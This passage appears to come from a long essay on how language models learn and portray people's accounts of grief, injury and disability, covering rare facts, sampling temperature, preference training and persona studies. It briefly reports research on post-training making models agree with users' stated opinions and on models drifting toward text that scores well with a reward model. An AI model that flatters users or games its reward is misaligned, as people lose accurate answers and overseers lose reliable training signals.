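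The more details a user gives about herself, the fewer people in the corpus share all of them. Many people have written about losing a mother, but few have written about losing an estranged mother who died in prison. A model may have learned little from so few accounts, or may have trouble using what it did learn.

Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a model that has only been through pretraining should give wrong answers about at least 20 percent of birthdays. Some details in a first-person account are similarly hard to infer. A model can't work out from the rest of the corpus that one woman's insurer took five months, but it can learn about her pain at night from other people with spinal injuries who describe something similar. So rarity is most damaging to details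 that are peculiar to one person. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rare information, models asked about rare subjects often give fluent but false answers instead of expressing uncertainty.

Current models store more rare facts than they can directly recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, the researchers gave each model the passage leading up to a fact and asked it to supply the missing name or date. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions without the passage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited. It could directly recall 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3 percent of the rare ones. Letting the model reason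 before answering raised recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular facts by 11.3.

An unusual account may likewise affect a model's answer only when the prompt resembles it. A user who admits that she is relieved and asks whether others have felt the same gives the model a good cue, but one who is too ashamed to mention her relief and asks what grief is like does not. The storage figures are probably too optimistic for personal accounts, because Wikipedia repeats and cross-references its facts much more than forums repeat the details of any one person's life.

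Models also tend to omit the less common of two versions. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions on which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. They found the disagreements in web pages that scored too low to pass a common quality filter. That filter uses the same DCLM scorer that raised the share of forums and blogs in Wettig and colleagues' comparison. Kimi K3, the best of the 32 models tested, gave both versions for 52.4 percent of the questions and only one version for another 45.3 percent.

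The researchers counted how many pages in a public corpus supported each version. Models gave only one version more often when more pages supported the more common version, and gave both more often when more pages supported the less common one. This is only a correlation, and the corpus stands in for training data that most developers do not publish. Still, it suggests that keeping a few more of the unusual accounts could improve a model's coverage more than adding many more common ones. Unlike two conflicting dates, two different reactions to a death can both be true, and the one a model omits may be the user's own.

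### How sampling favors the common

Even a model with perfect probabilities can produce common reactions too often, because developers can change how it chooses among tokens. The usual setting for this is temperature, *T*. A model raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

*new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ the sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens*

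*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) explains that a temperature of 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures favor tokens that were already probable. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives about 78, 20 and 2 percent.

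| Temperature | "Lost" | "Relieved" | "Nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.01% |

If a thousand people each asked such a model for one account of a mother's death at a temperature of 0.5, about 22 of them, rather than 100, would get the numb reaction.

These figures are exact because the reaction depends on a single word. When a reaction takes several words, the result also depends on how the sentence could continue. In an example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), 40 percent of two-token answers begin with the less common token. A temperature of 0.5 reduces this to 30.8 percent, whereas squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole answers would reduce it to 21.3 percent. The results differ because temperature is applied to one token at a time, without accounting for how probable the rest of each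 answer is.

Small effects add up over a long account. Suppose an account has ten independent details, and 80 percent of writers are typical on each. Only about 11 percent of accounts are typical in all ten (0.8¹⁰), so most writers are unusual in at least one. At a temperature of 0.5, a model produces the typical option 94 percent of the time instead of 80, and about 55 percent of its accounts are typical throughout. Each choice would look reasonable, but entirely typical accounts would be about five times as common as they are among real writers.

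Users of current models cannot always change the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests that set a temperature can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5. In *GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message stating that GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1. At that temperature, the 60, 30 and 10 percent would not change. If such a model still described nearly every bereaved person as lost, something other than temperature would have to be the cause, such as preference training.

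Sampling at a higher temperature would bring relief and numbness back into the model's answers, but at random, because it adds no information about which user had spent eleven years as a carer.

### When typical reasons replace a person's own

A man tells a chatbot that he felt relieved when his father died. He is relieved because his father used to beat him and can no longer call him. Most people who write about such relief have watched a parent suffer, and the chatbot replies that it is natural to be glad his father's pain is over. The reply correctly identifies his relief but attributes it to the more common reason.

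The mistake is partly factual, and it may lead to bad advice, such as suggesting that he write down his happiest memories. It is also partly moral, because his reason, unlike the typical one, includes an accusation against his father. By assuming the typical reason, the chatbot replaces his account of a wrong with an account of an illness. He can correct the chatbot, but he may have mentioned his relief partly to find out whether he could safely say more.

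A person's reasons also determine what would put things right. If a hospital read the woman's post about her consultant, it might assume she was making the most common complaint about bad news, that the doctor was cold, and train its consultants to speak more gently. They could still explain a patient's prognosis to her husband while she lay between them. The hospital would have correctly judged that the consultant did something wrong, but it would fail Hills's test of moral understanding, which is to draw the right conclusion about a new case from the right reason.

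Unusual reasons can matter to other people too. Carmita Wood told the unemployment office that she had left her job for personal reasons, an ordinary answer. Anyone who assumed a typical explanation would have made her harassment harder to discover. When people have no established name for a wrong, the first accurate descriptions of it are likely to be rare, and a model that favors familiar explanations could mistake them for something else.

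Typical reasons are still useful. A hospice deciding whether its leaflet should mention relief needs to know how many relatives feel it and why, and one man's history would not help much. Many bereaved people are comforted to learn that their reaction is common. People can also be wrong about their own reasons, so a friend who suggests another explanation is sometimes right. But a chatbot that assumes the man's reason is the usual one decides for him, instead of offering a suggestion he can reject, as the friend does.

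More training would not have solved this problem, because nothing in his message distinguished him from a man who had sat beside a dying father he loved. The chatbot could have asked what had changed for him since the death.

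## How post-training changes what a model says about suffering

If a chatbot comforts a bereaved man instead of asking him a question, its training probably rewarded comforting replies. After a model has learned from its corpus how people write about a death, developers train it further on judgments of which replies are better. If most raters choose the comforting ones, the model will produce them more often than it would after training on the corpus alone.

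### How preference training works

Preference training usually has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person or another AI model chooses the better one.
2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that the raters chose.
3. The first model writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty discourages the model from moving far from its earlier version, because it might otherwise drift into strange text that happens to score well.

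Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, leaves out the reward model and adjusts the first model directly to the chosen and rejected answers.

The third step has a known ideal solution. Training tries to maximize

*average reward − β × distance from the earlier model*

where β is a number that sets the strength of the penalty, and the distance is zero only if the new and old probabilities are identical. The best possible result is

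*new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)*

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and exp(*x*) is 2.718 to the power *x*. This is the best result because the quantity being maximized equals a constant minus β times the distance between the model's probabilities and the ones in the formula. It is therefore largest when the two are the same.

Suppose half of a model's accounts of a first year after a spinal injury are bleak and half are hopeful, and the hopeful ones score one point higher in reward. In the most common kind of reward model, a one-point advantage means a rater comparing the two would choose the hopeful account 73 percent of the time. At a β of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a hopeful account by exp(2), or about 7.4, so hopeful accounts become 88 percent of the output. At a β of 0.25, it multiplies the odds by about 55, and hopeful accounts become 98 percent.

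| β | Hopeful share if it starts at 50% | Hopeful share if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 86% |

A preference that raters express only about three times in four can thus remove nearly all the bleak accounts. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, but in simple experiments, models' outputs shift in the direction it predicts. *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (2024) reports that rewarding GPT-2, a small early model, for positive text raised its average positivity score from 0.27 to 0.80. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an earlier experiment with human raters. Before training, a model continued a passage about a local politician by describing a violent election campaign. After training, it wrote that he was "a very nice guy".

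Raters may also favor whatever is familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they tend to prefer answers to which a pretrained model already assigns high probability, even among equally correct ones. Under the formula, if each answer's reward includes β times the logarithm of its old probability, training squares the old probabilities, which has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. In the example of the thousand people who posted about their mothers' deaths, a model could therefore underrepresent relief and numbness even at a temperature of 1.

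### What a model has learned and what it will say

A model that seldom writes bleak accounts may still have learned a great deal from them. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it, such as a kitchen table set for two with a man's photograph and a small urn at one place. He trained simple classifiers to identify the emotion from the models' internal numbers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier for Llama-3-8B scored 0.988 before post-training and 0.981 afterwards. The model had learned to distinguish grief from other emotions in pretraining, and post-training barely reduced that ability.

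Post-training can make a model's answers reflect its knowledge better or worse. *Represented but misread* compares six pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Using any model's internal activations, classifiers could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, including negated statements. Several pretrained models nevertheless judged the negated statements badly, and post-training corrected this. But post-training made the models less accurate, on average, at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Adding 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to one model's training improved its judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgments of chat messages. Training a model on conversations with people in crisis might similarly change what it tells a student who is writing an essay about abuse.

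Post-training can also make a model more inclined to agree with the user. According to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), post-training hardly changed the parts of a model that retrieve an answer, but it more than doubled the average effect of the ten parts that most strongly carry an opinion stated in the prompt. If this also happens in conversations about mistreatment, it would matter most for people who play down what happened to them. A model might agree with a woman who writes "I'm sure the consultant was only trying to help", even if it would have recognized the mistreatment had she described the scene without comment.

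Training that changes what a model says can also change its underlying outlook, as Wu and colleagues found, so a model may not still store everything it has stopped saying. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) trained a model to stop writing as though it were distressed, and the internal signs of negative emotion also decreased.

### Less conflict, but not less sadness

In *Narrative Flattening*, the most detailed comparison of training stages on emotional text, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker* at four different points. They had four versions of the same OLMo model, from pretrained to fully post-trained, finish the stories, then used a classifier to label the main emotion of each sentence.

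| Who finished the story | Conflict | Surprise and curiosity | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human author | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Pretrained model | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| Fully post-trained model | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

Li and colleagues report that the pretrained model had 27 points more conflict than human writing and the post-trained model had 12.5 points less. Post-training overcorrected, but it left the model closer to people on conflict, so these percentages do not support their claim that it moved the model further from people on each of these measures. Because the pretrained model also differed from human writing, it is a poor standard for judging what post-training removes.

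Sadness and loss stayed fairly stable from supervised fine-tuning onward. If this carries over to first-person accounts, the grief in the woman's post about her spinal injury is more likely to survive than her anger at the consultant. Losing her anger would be especially bad for moral knowledge because, unlike most of her grief, it is about something a person did wrong.

The model's endings also became more alike. When it finished the same story five times, the variation in style among the endings fell to 83 percent of the pretrained level after supervised fine-tuning, and to about 40 percent after preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes similar work by Liu, who found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, all of a model's answers had the same meaning for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in one test.

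Older evidence suggests that the hopeful endings in the worked example are realistic for a language model. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) reports that 14.6 percent of human stories followed a steady decline, compared with 1.3 percent of GPT-4's. Preference training is one possible cause, but the comparison did not include a version of GPT-4 without that training.

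Post-training can increase or reduce the distress a model expresses. Soligo and colleagues gave models impossible puzzles and kept rejecting their answers. Google's Gemma 3 27B responded with lines such as "I give up", and more than 70 percent of its eight-turn conversations reached a high level of apparent frustration. The rate was below 1 percent for every model tested outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. The researchers then had pretrained and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue the same half-written answers. The pretrained versions expressed broadly similar levels of distress, but post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. Further training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers cut Gemma's rate of highly frustrated responses from 35 to 0.3 percent.

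These responses were about the model's own failures rather than a user's suffering. But they show that a model's emotional tone depends on its developer's particular training data, and that a few hundred examples can change it.

### One answer for many people

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether preference training also reduces differences between the people a model imitates. Suppose half of all bereaved people say on a given day that they feel relieved. This could be because half of them always feel relieved, or because each of them feels relieved half the time. They differ in how they tend to feel only in the first case, but a simple count of answers cannot distinguish the two.

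The researchers therefore asked 150 simulated people, twice each, which color they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". They compared how much one person's two answers differed with how much different people's answers differed. On the resulting measure of real differences between people, human participants scored 15.82, far higher than any model. Preference training lowered the models' scores by about 0.5 on average, so it explains only a small part of the gap.

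In a second task, participants judged which of two things was more similar to a third, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. The researchers estimated the probability that people had more than one concept of each thing, which was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models were well below both figures, and preference training reduced the probability by a further 0.08. The models also did not show more disagreement about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers take more care over political subjects in preference training. If so, the same could happen with disability or abuse, which people also disagree about and developers also handle carefully. All the models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the Gemma family was a partial exception to the pattern.

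Opinion surveys give a similar result. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), pretrained Qwen3 models matched the spread of people's answers better than their post-trained versions did at every size tested. However, the largest pretrained model did little better than it would have by spreading its answers evenly.

Models also draw more uniform moral lessons than people do. The fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which a hardworking ant refuses to share food, might teach one reader that hard work pays off and another that those with plenty should share. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected 588 lessons from people who read summaries of 14 novels in 14 languages, and had seven models write lessons for the same summaries. Nearly all the models wrote lessons that were more alike across languages than people's. For one story, GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages.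 GPT-4o and Gemini also overrepresented common values such as security and benevolence, and underrepresented rarer ones such as power and pleasure.

Even the lessons written by people differed only slightly between languages, and Wu and Piper did not compare models before and after post-training. But their readers consistently preferred GPT-4o's lessons to those written by people, including people from their own culture. This suggests how preference training could unintentionally reduce variety. A reader in Hungary and a reader in Brazil may each choose the more general lesson because it is well put, and rewarding both choices would do little to make a model write different lessons for them.

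A small part of the post-training data can strongly affect what a model writes. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models write a total of 20,000 stories. Half of the stories featured a lighthouse, and 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker". These words are rare in published novels and in pretraining data. In the post-training data of OLMo 3, only about 3,000 of 79,000 stories contained any of them. Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but did not test, that training steers models away from the many stories with adult content or copyrighted characters, leaving these harmless ones as the safest choice. Training a model away from graphic accounts of abuse might likewise leave it with a few mild ones.

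### When a model rewrites someone's story

Many people now ask a model to improve an account they have written. For *Voice Under Revision*, Tom van Nuenen collected 300 personal narratives, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit and oral history recordings. He had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each one under three different instructions: improve the story, just rewrite it, or improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. This produced 2,700 rewrites.

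He measured 13 features of style. When told to improve the stories, all three models changed all 13 in the same direction. The table gives the average changes.

| Feature that increased | Change | Feature that decreased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashes | +325.7% | Contractions | −31.4% |
| Commas | +66.6% | Repetition of vocabulary | −19.9% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +52.7% | Share of text made up of its 50 commonest words | −11.5% |
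| Richness in words used only once | +32.7% | First-person pronouns | −8.6% |
| Emotion words | +14.4% | Function words such as "the" and "of" | −8.4% |
| Word length | +8.5% | | |
| Sentence length | +7.1% | | |
| Variety of letter sequences | +3.2% | | |

The average change was 1.11 standard deviations, which is large by convention. It was smallest for GPT-5.4 (0.60) and largest for Gemini (1.45). Asking for a rewrite instead of an improvement made almost no difference (1.16). Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by 32 percent, to 0.76, but 85 percent of the changes still went in the same direction. This instruction reduced what the models added, such as emotion words, more than what they removed, such as the word "I".

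Instructing Claude to preserve a writer's voice sometimes backfired. One writer described feeling "the purest form of happiness" after messaging a stranger who seemed unhappy. Claude replaced this with a happiness that "settles over you softly".

The rewrites kept most of the meaning and used more emotion words than the originals, but they lost some of the writer's point of view and reasoning. Phrases such as "looking back" and abstract nouns such as "realization" became more common, while words such as "because" became rarer. The changes in "looking back" and "because" persisted even when the models were supposed to preserve the writer's voice.

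In an invented example, the woman writes "I'm still angry because he told my husband and not me", and a model changes this to "Looking back, I realize how much dignity matters in difficult moments." The new sentence is true and she might like it, but nobody could learn from it what the consultant should have done differently. By Hills's standard for moral understanding, a reader would have the conclusion without the reason. If she posts the revised version, later models will learn from it.

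Van Nuenen notes that his design cannot show whether pretraining, post-training or something else causes these changes. He also did not test whether readers notice them. The pattern was almost the same at sampling temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, so temperature does not explain it.

### What developers are trying to prevent

Developers have good reasons to shape what models say about suffering. If a newly paralysed man asks whether his life will be worth living, a model should not answer with an account drawn at random from everything people have written, because some of those people had decided that their own lives were not worth living.

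OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes preventing serious harm to users among its goals. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the intended default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts, who helped train ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm a conversation down and guide people toward professional care when appropriate. OpenAI reports that this reduced responses falling short of its desired behavior by 65 to 80 percent, but that figure doesn't measure whether users were better off.

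*SpecEval* (2025) reports that Anthropic says it trained its Claude 4 models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Honesty should also rule out a model's claiming to have suffered. Asked about life with a spinal injury, a pretrained model may well write "I broke my back in 2011", because people with such injuries begin their accounts that way. A newly injured user could take comfort from this, falsely believing that someone had been through the same thing and recovered a good life. An article on the site Techyes summarizes a similar request in an earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines as "show empathy without faking emotions".

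The case against false claims of experience is very strong, and avoiding them limits what a model can say very little. It can still write "some people are still angry a year later because doctors talked to their relatives instead of them" without pretending to be one of them. The case for a calm and hopeful tone depends much more on who is asking. That tone may help the man who asks at three in the morning. It would not help a hospital manager who wants to know why patients complain, or a woman who wonders whether she is unreasonable to be angry fourteen months later. If a model tells her about sadness and adjustment but never about anger, she may conclude that her anger is unreasonable.

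A model that dwelt on every grievance could also do harm by persuading someone that a clumsy remark was an injustice. Developers therefore have to judge when frankness helps, instead of setting one default tone for everyone.

### Restoring variety

Simple attempts to make models' responses vary as much as people's have had limited success. Murthy and colleagues raised the temperature and gave each simulated person an age, a job and a home town. Both changes slightly increased the differences between simulated people, but never to human levels, and unrelated or scrambled text in the prompt increased them more than the personal details did. When Wu and Piper prompted models in each reader's own language, Gemini's lessons varied more across languages and GPT-4o's varied less, but both models' lessons remained much more alike than people's.

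Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with a request for five jokes about coffee. Someone whose mother has just died could ask for five ways people feel after such a death, and might see relief listed among them without having to mention it first. But the probabilities come from the same post-trained model, so they may not match how common each feeling is.

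Other methods change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several, including one that keeps rare but good answers when choosing preference pairs and another that rewards novelty. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models' output is too varied rather than too uniform, and that supervised fine-tuning on examples of the desired text can reduce either problem.

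To train a model to reflect the range of people's reactions to suffering, a developer would need to know, for example, what share of people feel relieved, angry or numb after a death. The developer can't get these shares from forum posts, because the people who post differ from those who don't. Even with the right shares, the model would still need evidence of how a particular user felt.

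## Models' portrayals compared with what people say of themselves

Researchers can find out what a language model has learned about a group by having it answer questions as a member, then comparing its answers with what members say about themselves. They usually give the model only a label, such as "a person with blindness", so the rest of the portrayal has to come from its training.

### Cheerful posts about disability

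In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) had three models write social media posts in which a disabled person introduces themselves. The prompts combined six kinds of person (someone with an unspecified disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression) with six activities, such as describing the day's emotions or asking the community a question. Each model answered all 36 prompts ten times, which produced 1,080 posts. The researchers compared these with 1,250 posts from six Reddit forums on the same subjects, after checking by hand that the writers were disabled people describing their own lives.

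A program that scores tone from lists of positive and negative words rated at least 96 percent of each model's posts as positive, but 53 percent of the Reddit posts as negative. Another program found signs of moderate or severe depression in 47 percent of the Reddit posts, 4 percent of Gemini 1.5 Flash's, one of Mixtral's 360, and none of GPT-4o-mini's, although a sixth of the prompts had asked for a person with depression.

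The subject matter differed too. "Job", "school", "pain", "doctor", "money", "denied" and "lawyer" were much more typical of the Reddit posts, while "community", "journey", "inclusion" and "grateful" were more typical of the models' posts. The models' posts also tended to move from a challenge through growth to acceptance, much like Frank's quest narrative. A member of the autism forum wrote "I'm so close to a meltdown at all times", whereas Gemini's autistic character wrote "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents". The difference affects moral knowledge as well as tone, because the generated posts that Bombieri and colleagues quote call for a more inclusive world but accuse no one. A reader could not learn from them, for example, that an office had wrongly denied someone a benefit.

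The comparison probably overstates the gap. Every prompt asked for an introduction, and people who introduce themselves to strangers usually try to be pleasant, whereas people often post on a support forum because something has gone wrong. A depression forum supplied 204 of the real posts, but this cannot explain much of the difference, because even if all 204 were negative, about 44 percent of the remaining posts would be too. The models date from 2023 and 2024. No disabled people judged whether the generated posts seemed true to life.

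Much of the cheerfulness was unrelated to disability. When the prompt asked only for "a person", almost all the posts were still positive, with hikes, sunsets and avocado toast. These models seem to have learned that social media posts should be upbeat, whoever writes them.

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *A Tale of Two Identities* by giving people and models the same questions, such as "Please describe your average day." They collected answers from 126 people in the United States, then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer as people with matching demographic details. When answering as Hispanic people, the models averaged 0.81 on a measure of positive tone, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic participants. The models also used words such as "heritage", "resilience" and "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") far more than participants did. The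 study is about race rather than illness, but it suggests that models can be too cheerful even when the people they are compared with are also introducing themselves.

Models' stories about migration have a similar bias. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* describes a 2026 finding that ChatGPT and Gemini tend to give noncitizens a hero's journey toward economic success, with little about trauma or living without legal status. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) compared how people in Bangladesh and eight generated characters, including a Muslim and a political supporter, answered culturally specific questions. The models' answers were again more positive (5.99 against 5.60), although the study made this comparison within a poor country and did not test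 how models portray its poorest people.

### Lower scores on questionnaires

Models can also make people's lives seem worse than they are. The clearest evidence comes from questionnaires, which give models little opportunity to write in an upbeat style.

In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7, complete the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. The models answered for 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Half the prompts described the person as a clinician would, and half were in the first person. Keough told the models to base their answers on how likely the symptoms were for such a person, then compared the 28,800 responses with a national health survey. In every group the survey covered, the simulated people were more depressed than the real ones.

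| Income group | Real average | Simulated average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.25 | 9.73 | 5.48 |
| Low, and enrolled in Medicaid | 5.52 | 9.73 | 4.21 |
| Middle | 3.12 | 6.27 | 3.15 |
| High | 2.23 | 4.98 | 2.75 |

The difference is largest for people with low incomes, but part of it comes from the choice of comparison group. The descriptions of poor people mentioned Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and poor people enrolled in Medicaid are more depressed than poor people in general. When the comparison is with poor Medicaid enrollees, the excess falls to 4.21 points, about the same as for White people of all incomes (4.24). The models clearly exaggerated poor people's depression, but it is less clear that they exaggerated it more than they did everyone else's.

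The real survey data are mostly from before 2020, and depression has become more common since. Using figures from 2021 to 2023 reduced the differences by about a point without eliminating any. A request to fill in questionnaires about depression, anxiety and drinking may also have suggested to the model that the person was a patient. Although the simulated people were too depressed on average, Keough found no severe cases in 14,400 responses. Someone reading these responses would think ordinary poor people were more depressed than they are, and wouldn't learn about the worst-off.

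The best comparison so far for disability is *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling* (Bombieri and Rospocher, 2025), which had four models fill in a 13-question survey as residents of the United States, 200 times for each kind of person. When the prompt gave no further details, the models' average life satisfaction was between 7.4 and 8.06 out of 10, well above the 5.96 in real survey data. When the prompt specified a disability, average satisfaction fell in all four models, to 4.3 in Gemma 3. The simulated disabled people also tended to have less education and lower earnings. The results show that Gemma 3 associates disability with a much less satisfying life, but they cannot show that 4.3 is too low, because the paper does not report how satisfied disabled people say they are.

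Other studies test how models answer questions about disabled people, instead of asking the models to answer as disabled people. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 models on 234 ordinary questions, such as "How can parents support children's education at home?", and on nine versions of each that mentioned a type of disability. Compared with answers to the ordinary questions, answers to the disability versions were at least 5 percent worse in tone in 50 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the model. Another model, acting as a judge, rated their quality lower in 23 to 57 percent of cases.

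These percentages are hard to interpret because the formula counts only the answers that got worse. If scores varied at random, nearly half the answers would get worse and a similar number would get better. An answer about vision impairments also has to use words like "impairment", which can lower its tone score even if the answer isn't unkind. The factual mistakes are more convincing evidence of a problem. Llama-3.1-8B suggested wheelchair accommodations for people with visual impairments and Braille for people with hearing impairments.

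*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) evaluated models' answers to survivors whose abusers used technology to control or monitor them. The models often recommended parental control software because app stores allow it, even though an abuser can use it to spy on someone. Participants worried that following some of the advice could make the abuse worse. Because the study tested advice, it does not show how accurately a model would describe living with this kind of abuse, but someone who understood that life would probably have seen the danger in the software.

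In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 social groups. The models rated historically marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and rated privileged groups more positively. All five models also matched human ratings more closely for some groups than for others, with differences by disability and socioeconomic status, among other characteristics. Because the study concerns stereotypes, it compares the models with what people think of a group, which may differ from what the group's members say about their own lives.

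### Why portrayals can be both too rosy and too bleak

Some of these results seem to conflict only because they use different comparisons. Bombieri and colleagues found that generated posts by disabled characters were far more cheerful than posts by real disabled people, but contained more words about sadness and fewer about joy than generated posts by characters with no stated disability. A model can therefore portray disabled people as happier than they say they are, but less happy than it portrays people with no stated disability.

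The task also matters, because someone writing a public post can mention a hard life and still end hopefully, while a life satisfaction question requires a single number. Bombieri and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate disability with negative emotions from web text, and that later training to avoid offensive or harmful answers adds the positive language. That would fit the way preference training favors hopeful text, but they did not test this explanation by comparing models before and after post-training.

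Both errors could affect the same person. If a newly paralyzed man asks a model to describe life with a spinal injury, he may read about gratitude and personal growth and conclude that he is coping unusually badly. If his doctor asks the same model to estimate his quality of life, she may get a number so low that she wonders whether treatment is worthwhile. Making the model more positive or more negative overall would make one of these answers worse.

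### Members of a group or outsiders imitating them

A model's portrayal of a group can have the right tone and still reflect what outsiders imagine. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, with 3,200 participants in the United States and 16 identities, including Black women, members of Generation Z and people with impaired vision. For each identity, some participants answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of the group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered each question 100 times in the role of each identity.

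Their main test had four steps:

1. They deleted words that named the group, so that these could not make answers look similar.
2. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning.
3. For each of the model's answers, they found the most similar answer by a member and the most similar answer by an imitator.
4. They checked whether the model's answers were closer, on average, to those of the members or the imitators.

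They repeated the comparison with five other measures of similarity, which made 24 comparisons per group across the four models. On the question "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?", the models were significantly closer to the imitators in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people, the highest figure. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

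In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 spoke as someone with impaired vision and mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". An outsider told to imagine poor eyesight might well think of that, but someone who has lived with it for years would be more likely to talk about immigration itself.

Wang and colleagues think this happens because writers seldom state their own identity, so a passage that mentions "a blind person" is often written by someone who isn't blind. This would also explain the result for White people, who rarely mention their race when writing about themselves. When the researchers replaced "a Black man" with a name more common among Black men, such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. Names made less difference for White people.

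If this explanation is right, asking a model to speak as "a disabled person" may be a poor way to draw on first-person accounts. The woman with the spinal injury writes about her wheelchair, her insurer and her consultant, and may never call herself a disabled person in the post. A prompt that describes her situation might bring the model closer to what she and people like her have written. Wang and colleagues did not test this for disability.

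### Too many average patients

Wang and colleagues also tested for flattening by measuring how much the answers within each group differed. The models' answers were less varied than people's on every question and by nearly every measure. When they sorted the answers into five categories, for instance by how difficult the answers made life seem, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 usually fell into only three. The models often wrote that non-binary people struggle to get others to use their pronouns, but overlooked those who use "he" as well as "they". Raising the temperature did not solve the problem, because GPT-4's answers became nonsense before they were as varied as people's.

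Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to pretraining, which they say trains models to produce the most likely text. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the pretraining loss is lowest when a model reproduces the full range of continuations. The use of only a brief label in the prompt and the narrowing effect of post-training are more likely causes. In Bombieri and Rospocher's survey, Gemma 3 filled in the questionnaire 200 times as an unspecified American and gave only 7 different sets of answers.

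Newer models have the same weakness. *The Average Patient* (November 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on eight health questionnaires. The main one was the PHQ-9, which asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The researchers told each model how depressed it should be and compared its answers with those of real people who had the same total score. People with the same total can have different symptoms. For example, a person can score 15 by having five symptoms nearly every day or by having all nine less often.

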